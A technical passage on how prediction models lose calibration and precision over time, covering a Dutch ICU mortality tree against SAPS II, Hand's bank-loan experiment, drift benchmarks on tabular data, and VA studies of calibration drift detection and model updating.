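The researchers compared the tree with the Simplified Acute Physiology Score II (SAPS II), an older, widely used measure of how ill an intensive care patient is. A patient gets points for factors such as age, abnormal blood tests and low blood pressure, and a logistic regression formula converts the total into a probability of death. The original formula came from a general adult population, so the researchers also created a recalibrated SAPS II by fitting new coefficients to their 4,578 development patients, without changing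 the score itself.

On the validation set, all three models had an AUC of 0.77. At the 80% cut-off, the original SAPS II flagged 203 patients, of whom 83% died. The tree flagged 210 patients and the recalibrated SAPS II flagged 136, both with a precision of 88%. De Rooij and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to +6 percentage points for the difference in precision between these two models.

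The tree and the recalibrated model flagged 112 patients in common, of whom 105 died (94%). The tree alone flagged another 98, of whom 79 died (81%). The recalibrated model alone flagged 24, of whom 14 died (58%). So the tree's wider coverage was useful, at least on patients from the same period.

The tree already showed a possible weakness at validation. Among the 1,594 validation patients who met the entry criteria for SAPS II, which mainly exclude people recovering from heart surgery, the tree's AUC was 0.72 and the recalibrated model's was 0.75.

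### Observed and expected deaths

The follow-up studies judged the models mainly by the *standardized mortality ratio* (SMR), the number of deaths observed divided by the number expected. The expected number is the sum of the patients' predicted risks. For a tree, this means multiplying the number of patients in each leaf by that leaf's predicted risk and adding up:

$$\text{SMR}=\frac{\text{observed deaths}}{\sum_{\ell} n_\ell\,p_\ell},$$

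where $n_\ell$ is the number of later patients in leaf $\ell$ and $p_\ell$ is the leaf's death rate in the development data. A ratio of 1 means that the total number of deaths matched the prediction, and a ratio below 1 means that fewer patients died than expected.

Within a single leaf, the formula reduces to later mortality divided by training mortality. A ratio of 0.9 in the coma leaf would mean that 80% of its later patients died, compared with 89% in the training data. Across the whole tree, however, fewer deaths than expected in one leaf can cancel out more deaths than expected in another.

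### How a PreControl chart works

The ratio will move up and down from month to month even if nothing has changed. *Statistical process control*, a method that began in manufacturing, can distinguish this ordinary variation from a real change. *Statistical Process Control* (2024), a primer on its use in healthcare, separates "common cause" variation, which is part of the process itself, from variation with a "special cause" outside it. Reducing common-cause variation requires changing the process, while a special cause has to be found before anyone can deal with it.

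Minne, Eslami and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical process control for monitoring standardized mortality ratios of a classification tree*, used a version called a PreControl chart. They had 12,143 later admissions of patients aged 80 or over, from January 2004 to July 2009. For the logistic model, the procedure was as follows:

1. Put the later admissions in date order and cut them into 30 subsets of equal size. Each has about 405 patients and covers two or three months.
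2. Draw 3,000 random samples of the same size from the old validation set and calculate the ratio in each. The mean and standard deviation of these values show what to expect if nothing changes.
3. Mark three zones on the chart. The green zone extends two standard deviations either side of the mean, the yellow zone covers two to four, and anything further out is red.
4. Plot the ratio for each later subset. The model counts as unstable if two consecutive points fall outside the green zone, or if any point is in the red.

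The rule about consecutive points prevents most false alarms. If the ratio is normally distributed and nothing has changed, a single point falls outside the green zone about 4.6% of the time, so a series of 30 has a 75% chance of containing at least one such point. The chance of two in a row somewhere in the series is about 6%.

However, the chart reacts slowly to small changes. If 30.5% of patients die, as in the validation set, a subset of 405 has about 124 deaths, and its ratio has a standard deviation of roughly 0.065. The green zone then runs from about 0.87 to 1.13. If the true ratio fell to 0.94 at the start and stayed there, the chart would raise an alarm within 30 subsets only about 40% of the time. A chart that stays green is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model has not changed. The ratio for all 12,143 patients together is a much more sensitive test.

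### The tree held steady and the logistic model did not

The tree passed both tests. Minne and colleagues found that its ratio was stable across the 30 subsets and was 1.00 ± 0.012 for the whole period. The recalibrated SAPS II had a ratio of 0.94 ± 0.01 and was unstable. Its points trended downward but stayed in the green zone for roughly the first four years, and then four in a row fell in the lower yellow zone.

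| | Tree | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, 1997–2003 holdout | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| AUC, 2004–2009 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| SMR, 2004–2009 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| SMR chart | stable | unstable |

The order is reversed for discrimination, where the tree had become the worse model. Its AUC barely changed, so it still ranked patients about as well as before. The gap between the models opened mostly because the logistic model's AUC was higher on the new patients, and a gap of the same size already existed in the old data among the patients eligible for SAPS II.

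Both models were applied to the same patients, with the same deaths, so the two ratios differ only because the models predicted different numbers of deaths. The logistic model predicted about 6% more than the tree (1.00 / 0.94 ≈ 1.06). If 30% of the patients died, that is about 230 more predicted deaths over the period.

### Is the tree robust or just insensitive?

Minne and colleagues concluded that the steady ratio only makes the tree seem to stay valid longer, and that the tree responds too little to changes in the patients.

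Rising SAPS II scores are a plausible cause. The average score rose between 2004 and 2009, while the death rate showed no trend. The logistic model depends entirely on the score, so its predictions had to rise. Its predicted risk is about 26% for a patient with a score of 40 and about 34% for a score of 45. By a rough calculation, a rise of less than two points in the average score is enough to add 6% to the expected deaths.

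In the tree, a patient's predicted risk changes only if the patient crosses one of the cut-offs. Someone with a coma score of 3 has the same predicted risk as someone with a score of 6. The tree uses blood pressure only for certain patients with low urine output, and then only checks whether it is above or below 72. Additional years past 80 make no difference. The patients could therefore become much sicker without many of them moving to a different leaf.

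Whether this is a fault depends on why the scores rose. If the patients were sicker, a flat death rate suggests that care had improved. The logistic model's 0.94 would then reflect that improvement, and the tree's 1.00 would have failed to show it. But scores can also rise without a change in health. SAPS II uses the worst value in the first 24 hours, so if staff take more measurements, they will tend to find worse values. In that case, the logistic model overestimated the risk, and the tree correctly predicted no more deaths than before.

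Other results favour the researchers' reading, though not decisively. The tree's lower AUC means that it misses some real differences in risk between patients within a year, so it probably also misses some of the differences between years. The individual hospitals' ratios in 2009 also ranged more widely under the tree (0.53 to 1.31) than under the logistic model (0.64 to 1.27), as they would if the tree adjusted less fully for how ill each hospital's patients were. This evidence is limited, because a range depends only on the two most extreme hospitals.

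A model's performance can stay stable while its patients change, so stable performance does not prove insensitivity either. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* applied control charts to a model that predicts blood culture results in an emergency department. The share of emergency patients admitted to the hospital fell outside the control limits, but the model's AUC and other performance measures stayed within theirs.

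For a risk flag, the more worrying possibility is that two real changes happened to cancel out. Suppose half the patients in a leaf are severely ill with a 96% risk of death, and the other half are less ill with an 80% risk. The leaf's precision is 88%. Five years later, better care has cut both risks by four points, but three-quarters of the patients are now severely ill. Precision is

$$0.75\times 0.92+0.25\times 0.76=88\%,$$

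exactly as before. The flag still works, but only for as long as the two changes offset each other. If care keeps improving and the mix stops changing, precision will start to fall.

### What happened inside the leaves

Individual leaves can change a good deal while the total stays stable. A companion paper, *Statistical process control for validating a classification tree model for predicting mortality* (2011), followed TM80+ for more than five years and examined the leaves as well as the whole tree. Its abstract refers to patterns of "(in)stability" and calls for timely recalibration of tree models, but gives no death rate for any leaf.

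The chart of the whole tree is almost useless for monitoring its most important leaves, because the overall ratio only loosely limits how far the precision of the 80% flag can have fallen. If the flag's coverage remained at 9.2%, it picked out about 37 patients in each subset. If their death rate fell from 88% to 75%, there would be about five fewer deaths among the 124 expected, which would lower the ratio by only 4%. Even a fall to 50% would lower it by about 11%, and a typical point would still be in the green zone.

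The total for the whole period is more informative. A fall to 75% throughout would mean about 140 fewer deaths and an overall ratio of 0.96, more than three standard errors below the reported 1.00. A loss that large is therefore unlikely unless deaths in other leaves rose by about the same number. A loss of five points would lower the ratio by only 1.5%, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

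Charting each leaf separately would avoid the cancelling, but some leaves contain too few patients for a useful chart. The leaf that did badly in the original holdout contained about 1% of patients, or about four per subset.

### Recalibration and the hospital rankings

The Dutch intensive care registry used these ratios to compare hospitals. Jagesar, Otten and colleagues note in *Comparative performance of intensive care mortality prediction models* that intensive care benchmarking frequently compares actual with predicted mortality. A hospital with a ratio above 1 has more deaths than expected for its patients, which may be a sign of poor care.

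An outdated model distorts this comparison. A hospital with 58 deaths where the model predicts 60 has a ratio of 0.97, slightly better than expected. If the model predicts 10% too many deaths everywhere, the correct expectation is about 54.5 and the ratio is 1.06. Correcting a uniform error like this doesn't change the order of the hospitals, but it changes which of them appear to have more deaths than expected.

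Minne and colleagues recalibrated both models on earlier data and recalculated the hospitals' ratios for 2009:

| Share of hospitals with a ratio above 1 | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic model | 15% | 35% |
| Tree | 38% | 29% |

For the logistic model, this number rose from three of 20 hospitals to seven. Four hospitals that had appeared better than expected now appeared worse. Recalibration also made the model's overall ratio stable again.

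The tree's figures are harder to explain, because its overall ratio was already 1.00. Recalibrating a tree usually means keeping the splits and recalculating each leaf's death rate from newer data. If the old rates were all still correct, this would have changed nothing. The fall from 38% to 29% therefore suggests that some leaves' death rates had drifted, and that hospitals with many patients in those leaves had been given the wrong expected number of deaths. However, the percentages fit a change from eight of 21 hospitals to six, and a hospital with a ratio of 1.01 needs only a tiny correction to cross the threshold.

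Before recalibration, 38% of hospitals were above 1 under the tree and 15% under the logistic model. Afterwards the figures were 29% and 35%, so most of the apparent disagreement between the models came from their age.

Recalibration helps a risk flag less than it helps a ranking. If mortality in the coma leaf fell to 75%, recalibration would correct the leaf's predicted risk from 89% to 75%, and a flag set at 80% would no longer include it. But the leaf would still contain the same mix of patients who die and patients who survive. To find a group with an 88% risk again, the researchers would need new splits and a new holdout to test them.

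## British bank loans: a tree that lost its lead over a simpler model

In a British study of bank loans, a tree's performance deteriorated more over time than a simpler model's, whereas in the Dutch study the tree's total of predicted deaths stayed accurate for longer than the logistic model's. Hand analysed 92,258 customers who took out 24-month unsecured personal loans from a major UK bank between January 1993 and November 1997. Of these customers, 8.86% went bad. The data included 17 predictors for each customer and covered only applicants the bank had accepted.

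### The experiment

Hand built both models on the 2,500 odd-numbered customers from 1 to 4,999. At the overall default rate, only about 220 of them would have defaulted. The simpler model was linear discriminant analysis, which dates from 1936. It gives each predictor a weight, adds up the weighted values and compares the total with a cut-off. Its weights best separate the average good customer from the average bad one, relative to the spread within each group. A short time in the current job adds the same number of points to everyone's score in this model, whereas in a tree it might count only for young customers with no savings.

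Hand then ran both models on the even-numbered customers up to 60,000. Those among the first 5,000 came from the same period as the training data but were not used in training, so the starting errors are not understated. The tree had the lower error at first, but its lead later began to shrink, most visibly from around the 40,000th customer.

The plain error rate is of little use here, because a model that accepts everyone is wrong only 8.86% of the time. Hand therefore weighted the mistakes so that accepting a bad customer costs about ten times as much as rejecting a good one. With these weights, the cost is proportional to

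$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of bad customers accepted}+\text{share of good customers rejected}),$$

which is 50% for random guessing.

Rules with the same score on this measure can differ widely in precision. Suppose one rule catches 60% of bad customers and wrongly flags 25% of good ones, while another catches 40% and wrongly flags 5%. Both have a weighted error of 32.5%, but at this bank's default rate the first has a precision of 19% and the second 44%. Hand's curves therefore show that the tree as a whole lost ground, but not how the precision of its riskiest leaf changed.

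### Two years without an outcome

The bank could not have built the tree during the period when it was clearly better than the simpler model. To get an unbiased sample from the first 5,000 customers, the bank would have to wait until two years after the 5,000th loan. New loans averaged about 1,560 a month, so some 37,500 more customers would arrive during the wait. Hand puts the tree's first possible use at around the 40,000th customer, which is when its lead started to fade.

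If lending was steady, the 60,000th customer arrived less than a year after that point, so the curves cover only the start of the period in which the tree could have been used.

Frequent rebuilding does not remove this delay. Hand notes that lenders update their rules every few months, but each new version still uses loans at least two years old if the lender waits for full outcomes. Survival models, which predict when a default will happen, can make some use of unfinished loans. A lender can also use a shorter outcome period, but it will then miss later defaults.

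Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring practitioner, writes in *Comment* that the outcome period is usually a year or more. The lender also needs time to collect enough applications, cover seasonal changes, build the model and install it. The oldest data are commonly three years old when the model goes live, and lenders often use it for another three years, by which time some of the cases behind its decisions are six years old.

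*Comment* (Stine, 2006) describes the same delay with a hiring model that Stine helped to build. The company had to wait two years to learn which employees succeeded. By the time it tried to use the model, the economy and the applicants had changed. The company had also rearranged its application form to emphasise the questions that the model relied on, so the answers probably no longer measured the same things. Stine calls the model a disappointment, but doubts that any other model would have worked after these changes.

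### Why fine patterns might fade first

Hand's explanation is that the broad features of a population are more likely to persist than the small ones, and that complex models get their advantage from the small ones. To gauge the size of that advantage, he first compared linear discriminant analysis with the best published result he could find for each of ten randomly selected data sets. The linear method achieved at least 85% of the best result's improvement over always guessing the larger class, and usually more than 90%.

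He also gives a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose each predictor has a correlation of $\tau$ with the outcome and $\rho$ with every other predictor. The share of the outcome's variance that $d$ predictors explain is then

$$\frac{d\,\tau^2}{1+(d-1)\rho}.$$

If predictors each correlate 0.5 with the outcome and 0.5 with each other, the first explains 25% of the variance in the outcome, the second adds 8 percentage points and the third adds 4. Later predictors add little because they mostly repeat information in the earlier ones.

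Stine shows that gains don't always shrink as predictors are added to a model. He constructs four predictors, each with the same weak correlation of about 0.17 with the outcome. As they enter the model one by one, the share of the outcome's variance explained rises to 3%, 11%, 24% and then 100%, so each predictor adds more than the last. Hand accepts that such examples exist but thinks that gains usually shrink in real data.

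Small gains don't necessarily fade faster than large ones, though they are easy to lose. Suppose the linear model has a weighted error of 32% and the tree 30%, which is 18 and 20 points better than guessing. If drift removes a quarter of each gain, the errors become 36.5% and 35%, and the tree still leads by 1.5 points. The lead disappears only if the patterns unique to the tree lose a much larger share of their value than the patterns both models use.

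Gayler reports that credit scorers generally expect main effects, where a predictor has the same effect on everyone, to be more stable than interactions, where its effect depends on another predictor. They usually include an interaction only when they can think of a lasting reason for it. If an automated search finds one that nobody can explain, they leave it out or limit its influence. A rule of the form "if A and B, then flag" is usually an interaction, and a search that picks rules by precision alone doesn't check whether there is a lasting reason for them.

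Gayler's compromise is to fit the linear model first and then grow a tree on its errors. Most of the prediction then comes from the linear model, which is more stable than the tree. The tree's corrections can still become outdated and make predictions worse, but the lender can reduce or remove them without rebuilding the whole model.

### An objection about how closely a model fits

Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, disputes the claim that old, simple methods are more durable. He agrees that a model should not fit its training data too closely if the population may change. But most modern methods have a setting that controls how closely they fit, such as the penalty per leaf in CART. A heavily pruned tree, like a linear model, captures only broad patterns. Without knowing how the population will change, there is no reason to expect the linear model's patterns to last longer.

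He adds that cross-validation sets the penalty too low when drift is likely. It tests each candidate tree on cases from the same period as the training data, so a split that works only in that period looks useful. He advises pruning harder than cross-validation suggests. Hand's account of the loan experiment does not describe the tree's size or pruning, so the tree may have lost its lead because it was too large.

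In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) concedes that older methods are not especially likely to simplify by the right amount. He still argues that a simple model is the better default when analysts don't know what kind of change to expect, because they then can't know how much to prune. This is reasonable advice, but it is a much weaker claim than a general rule that simple models hold up better over time.

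### How much one pair of curves can show

The experiment used one bank, one tree and one training sample. Trees can change a lot when the sample changes, and a different sample of 2,500 customers might have produced a tree that lost its lead earlier or never lost it. Stine had hoped for a larger collection of real cases in which complex models failed.

Chance also affects the size of the gap. A stretch of 10,000 customers contains 5,000 test cases, about 440 of which go bad. If the two models disagree about a fifth of the customers, the difference between their weighted errors has a standard error of about 1.1 points. A fall in the lead from 2 points to 1.5 would be hard to distinguish from a fall to zero, though the two have different implications for Hand's theory. Hand drew smoothed curves without error margins, so the turning point at the 40,000th customer is only approximate.

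### Ageing faster and ending up worse

Later researchers tested many more models, though few measured exactly what Hand claimed. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four methods on each of 32 data sets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. The methods were a penalised linear regression, a random forest (an average of many trees), XGBoost (a series of trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones) and a neural network. They simulated thousands of deployments by training on one year of data and testing after a random delay. Performance declined in 91% of the 128 combinations of method and data set.

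On one data set, the neural network began to fail after about a year while the linear model stayed accurate. This fits Hand's view, but the paper doesn't report how often each method declined, so we can't tell whether the linear models generally stayed accurate for longer.

Vela and colleagues measured ageing by dividing a model's later error by its error at training time. This ratio is a poor guide to which model to use. If one model's error doubles from 1 to 2 and another's rises from 2 to 2.5, the first has aged faster but still has the lower error.

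In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained networks to tell male from female portraits in American school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013, and tested each on later years. The accuracy of a large convolutional network, a type designed for images, fell from about 93% to 79%, while that of a small, simple network fell from 69% to 62%. The convolutional network lost almost twice as many points but was still 17 points ahead on average, although the gap closed on the most distant years.

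Which network aged faster depends on the measure. Guessing is about 50% accurate here, so the convolutional network lost about 32% of its gain over guessing, and the simple one lost about 37%. The researchers found a similar pattern in product reviews, where the closest-fitting models lost the most. But when the task was sorting scientific papers by subject, most types of model lost about the same amount. The researchers also warn that their comparison doesn't fully separate the type of network from its size. These tests used images and text, and results may differ for a table of loan applications.

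### Newer tests on tabular data

Benchmarks on tabular data give little support to a general preference for linear models. *TabReD* (2024) tests models on eight industrial data sets, using cases from after the training period. XGBoost beat the linear model on all eight. On the loan default task, which has 381,000 loans and 696 features, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.87 and the linear model had 0.82.

The benchmark does contain some evidence for Hand's concern. Its creators also shuffled the dates and repeated the test with random splits of the same size. On several data sets, XGBoost's lead over neural networks was larger with the random splits, so a same-period test would have exaggerated its advantage. This is possibly because a random split puts cases from the same weeks into both training and test data, and XGBoost benefits from the overlap. The creators don't list the loan data among their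 examples. Both methods are complex, so the result doesn't show that a linear model would have held up better.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, retested the benchmark with a different training procedure. The linear model had the worst average rank of all 20 methods. The loan results, however, differed greatly between the two studies for one kind of model:

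| Model | AUC on later loans, original benchmark | AUC on later loans, retest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Plain neural network | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The neural network was clearly better than the linear model in one study but barely better than guessing in the other. Ageing is an unlikely cause, since both studies tested on later loans from the same source. The difference probably comes from how the data was prepared or how the network was trained, and these choices can matter more than whether a model is simple or complex.

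The age of the training data also matters. The original benchmark set aside the most recent training-period cases to choose between versions of each model. In an earlier paper, *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) found that training on more recent cases improved performance near the start of the test period. Methods that predict from similar past cases had looked especially weak under drift, but they improved the most when a random split let recent cases into training. Some of their apparent weakness therefore came from old training data. A lender with 24-month loans can't fully apply this remedy, because its most recent loans don't have final outcomes yet.

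The effect of a data set's size can look like ageing. *Beyond IID* (2026), a larger benchmark, compares 11 models on 142 data sets. The models include large networks pre-trained to make predictions from tables, which did worse than older methods on the data sets with a time-based test. However, 57% of those data sets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others, and the networks generally perform poorly on large data sets. After an adjustment for size and other features, the time-based test made no significant difference.

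Most of these time-based tests also use data from only days or months later, far less than the two years in Hand's example. AUC measures the ranking of all cases, whereas a risk flag may depend on a single leaf. XGBoost combines many trees, so one bad leaf can have little effect on the total. Its success on later loans is good evidence against choosing a linear model by default, but weak evidence that a single high-precision leaf will stay precise. Following several methods for longer on the same people would better test how models perform as they age, and researchers at veterans' hospitals did this with seven kinds of model.

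## Veterans' hospitals: seven kinds of model on the same patients

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the country's largest health care system and keeps national records of its admissions. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, used these records to compare how the performance of seven kinds of model changed over time. The models included logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. They predicted death within 30 days of admission and acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) that began in hospital. The mortality results also appeared in Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018), *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*.

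| | Death within 30 days | Kidney injury in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Training year | 2006 | 2003 |
| Later admissions | 2007–2013 | up to 2012 |
| Ranking of patients | stable | stable, AUC about 0.75 |
| Calibration | worse for six of the seven models | worse for all seven |
| Main source of drift | changing mix of patients | falling rate of injury |

Van Calster and colleagues report that the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the models increasingly overestimated the risk. If their average prediction had stayed at 7.7%, it would have ended up 24% above the actual rate. The true gap may have been wider, because later patients were older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, which would tend to raise their predicted risk.

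Heart surgery in Great Britain and Ireland is a more extreme case. At the start of a study that ran from 2001 to 2011, a model called EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Calibration can also be off after only a year. *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* (Prescott, 2022) tested a newer VA model, built on 2017 and 2018 admissions, on patients from 2019. The model had an excellent AUC of 0.87, but it predicted that 4.67% of patients would die, and 4.29% did.

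Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, found 15 clinical studies that tried to correct for drift. Calibration worsened in all 11 studies that checked it, but ranking worsened in only three of the 12 that checked it. The review can't show how common drift is, because studies that set out to fix it are likely to use data that has it, and four of the 15 are by Davis. But it suggests that ranking usually lasts longer than calibration. The three exceptions all used data from one Boston hospital, which had changed its record-keeping system. After such a change, a model's inputs may no longer be stored under their old names. Automatically matching old and new codes didn't restore the ranking, but having clinicians group the inputs by meaning helped.

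### Why a flag at 80% loses precision

Suppose a model sorts 2,000 patients into four levels of risk, and its predictions are exactly right. Some years later the hospital sees the same number of survivors but half as many deaths at every level:

| Predicted risk | Died / survived, at first | Died / survived, later | Death rate, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 190 / 10 | 95 / 10 | 90% |
| 85% | 170 / 30 | 85 / 30 | 74% |
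| 50% | 100 / 100 | 50 / 100 | 33% |
| 10% | 140 / 1,260 | 70 / 1,260 | 5% |

As with the cardiac tree, the AUC stays the same when the outcome becomes rarer, here at 0.85. A flag for patients with a predicted risk above 80% covers the top two levels. Its precision falls from 90% (360 out of 400) at first to 82% (180 out of 220) later.

If the hospital recalibrates the model, the predicted risks become those in the last column. Only the top level is then above 80%, and the flag's precision returns to 90%. But it catches 95 of the 300 deaths, whereas the old flag would have caught 180.

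### Tracing the drift to its source

To find out why calibration had worsened, Davis and colleagues used a *membership model*, which predicts from a patient's features whether the admission comes from the training year or a later one. If it does no better than guessing, the mix of patients has not changed. They also refitted the prediction models every quarter to see whether the features still had the same relation to death.

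For mortality, the drift followed changes in the mix of patients. As in the leaf of borrowers who had changed jobs, a model that groups people with different risks becomes miscalibrated when their shares change, even if each person's risk stays the same.

For kidney injury, the main source of error was the falling rate of injury, which led all seven models to overestimate risk. The relation between some features and injury also changed, and this coincided with growing differences among the models.

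This evidence about timing doesn't prove a cause. A membership model may identify later admissions by something unrelated to risk, such as a new laboratory code. Davis also found that overprediction grew as event rates fell, so the changing mix may not fully explain the mortality results.

### Which methods drifted least

Among the mortality models, only the neural network's calibration stayed stable. The random forest and a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which pulls all the weights towards zero, drifted less than most of the regressions. For kidney injury, the random forest and the neural network again drifted less than the regressions. Davis concluded that regression models need more frequent checks, whereas Hand's loan experiment would suggest the opposite.

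Flexible models may have an advantage because they can separate types of patient that a regression treats alike. That can't explain the L2-penalised regression's results, because it has the same form as an ordinary regression. Its smaller weights may have made its predictions shift less when the patients changed, much like those of the Dutch mortality tree.

A random forest averages many trees, so its stability is little evidence that a single leaf will be stable. *Predicting Mortality After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in a Multiethnic Southeast Asian Population* compares several methods on patients who had a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. Single decision trees were among the least stable models in a later group of patients, while logistic regression and combinations of models did better. The trees' calibration was also unstable in the other test group, so the passage of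 time is not the only reason.

### A calibration curve that updates itself

Davis and her co-workers went on to build a system that detects drift and a test that chooses the repair. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, describe the detector. It relies on a *dynamic calibration curve*, a running estimate of how often the outcome occurs at each predicted risk. A simple version is

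$$\operatorname{logit}(q)=a+b\,\operatorname{logit}(p),$$

where $p$ is the model's prediction, $q$ is the estimated true risk, and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. With $a=0$ and $b=1$, the predictions are right as they stand. The detector works as follows:

1. The model predicts a patient's risk, and the hospital waits for the outcome.
2. The curve takes a small step towards that outcome. With a step size of 0.01, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% who survives lowers the curve at that point by about 0.4 percentage points, and one who dies raises it by about 0.1. If 80% of such patients still die, the steps cancel out. If fewer die, the curve gradually sinks.
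3. The system records the gap between the prediction and the curve as the current error.
4. An *adaptive window* stores recent errors and compares its older part with its newer part. If the average error has risen by more than chance would explain, the system raises an alarm.
5. The system then drops the older cases. Those that remain come from after the change, so the hospital can use them to update the model.

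The window grows while performance is steady, which makes slow drift easier to detect, and shrinks after a change. The Dutch control charts, by contrast, divide the admissions into subsets of equal size.

In simulations and case studies, the system detected calibration drift accurately. But it tracks an average over all patients, so it can miss a loss of precision in a small high-risk group, as the Dutch chart for the whole tree can.

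### Choosing the smallest update that works

After an alarm, the hospital can keep the model, shift all predictions by changing $a$, change both $a$ and $b$ to stretch or compress them as well, adjust them with a more flexible curve, or refit the whole model on new cases. In the four-level example, the odds of death halve at every level, so setting $a$ to −0.69 (the logarithm of one half) corrects every prediction exactly.

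Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, propose a test for making this choice. It compares the options on recent cases and recommends the simplest one whose performance is statistically indistinguishable from that of the more complex ones. This guards against overestimating the benefit of a complete refit, which on a few hundred patients will partly fit chance patterns in their data. Guo and colleagues note that the test recommends more extensive updates when calibration is worse, the model is more complex or the number of recent cases is larger. A small hospital may therefore keep a drifting model because it has too few cases to show that an update would help.

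A simple shift is sometimes enough to correct a model even when many risk factors have changed in their relation to the outcome. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* covers intensive care in Silesia, Poland, from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment for other factors, the relation to death differed significantly between periods for 15 of 37 risk factors. Yet a model tested on later patients needed little more than a new value of $a$, partly because the changes offset one another.

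Updating a model unnecessarily can make its calibration worse, which is a good reason to wait for an alarm before updating. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports simulations in which the event rate fell from 5% to 2% a year. Updated and unchanged models ranked patients equally well, but the unchanged model's calibration got steadily worse. When the event rate stayed constant, the updated models were further from perfect calibration than the unchanged one.

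*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, a study of lung-transplant patients, also provides evidence for frequent light updates. Frequent recalibration worked better than the other strategies. The researchers also tried a different selection test, which kept the current model in 12 of 24 quarterly checks, recalibrated it in seven and refitted it in five.

### Ten years of surgical patients

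In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) applied both tools to 1.7 million VA operations. They trained random forests on operations from 2013 to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days, and followed the models until 2023. The update test could recommend keeping a model or recalibrating it, but not refitting it.

The mortality model needed two recalibrations in ten years, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. All three needed one in 2014, the year after training. Some of the error corrected that year was probably there from the start and not due to ageing. On held-out operations from 2013, the pneumonia model already predicted 8% more cases than occurred.

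Recalibration kept the predicted risks of all three models in line with the outcomes, but it restored accuracy (the share of patients on the correct side of a fixed cut-off) only for readmission. The readmission rate had fallen from 9.3% to 7.3%. By the base-rate formula, that fall alone would reduce the readmission flag's precision from its initial 18% to 14.5%. Without updates, the flag caught a growing share of readmissions but made more mistakes overall, because it put more patients above the cut-off. After recalibration, it caught a smaller share of readmissions than it had in 2013.

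These updates used data from all patients together, so they didn't correct every group equally. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, and recalibration improved it for both without closing the gap.

In an earlier application to kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, a heart procedure, the tools led to one refit and two recalibrations in six years. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* reports that the updated model was better calibrated than the original, which overpredicted the risk.

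### A flag for the riskiest tenth

Some flags mark a fixed share of patients rather than everyone above a fixed probability. The VA's Care Assessment Needs score estimates the risk that a veteran will die or enter hospital within 90 days, and several VA offices treat the top tenth of scores as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the formula trained on 2016 data to more than five million veterans each December and counted outcomes up to the following March.

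| Score from December | Veterans with the outcome | Share of those flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 48% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 47% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 14.3% |

The AUC remained stable, but precision fell by four percentage points, almost entirely because the outcome became rarer. When a flag covers a tenth of all cases, its precision is the share of outcomes it catches, multiplied by the outcome rate and divided by 0.1. With the 2016 share and the 2020 outcome rate, this formula gives a precision of 14.4%.

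Recalibration can't improve this flag's precision, because it changes the predicted risks but not the order of the veterans, so the flag still selects the same tenth. The VA could raise precision by flagging fewer people or by building a model that ranks them better.

Kolla and colleagues link the decline mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospital use and many of the score's inputs changed, but the timing fits only in part. The biggest drop in precision, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came between the scores of December 2018 and December 2019. The outcomes for the December 2019 scores run to March 2020, and the pandemic disrupted American hospitals only from the middle of that month. Two or three weeks of disruption could hardly remove a fifth of all the outcomes in a three-month period. Veterans may have started going elsewhere for treatment, or the VA may have recorded hospital stays differently.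 Kolla and colleagues treat 2016 to 2018 as a period of gradual drift and 2019 to 2020 as one of sudden drift, so the biggest year-to-year drop falls between the two.

### A sepsis alert switched off

The pandemic affected another hospital flag much faster. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it was going off too often. Davis and colleagues report 43% more alerts, while Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, write that the alert rate more than doubled. Both can be right if the first figure counts total alerts and the second counts alerts per patient. With a third fewer patients in hospital, 43% more alerts would be 2.1 times as many per patient.

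COVID-19 brought in patients with fever and rapid breathing, which are also signs of sepsis, while hospitals were postponing routine treatment for healthier people. More alerts don't necessarily mean lower precision, since many of these patients were very ill, but staff still had to respond to each one.

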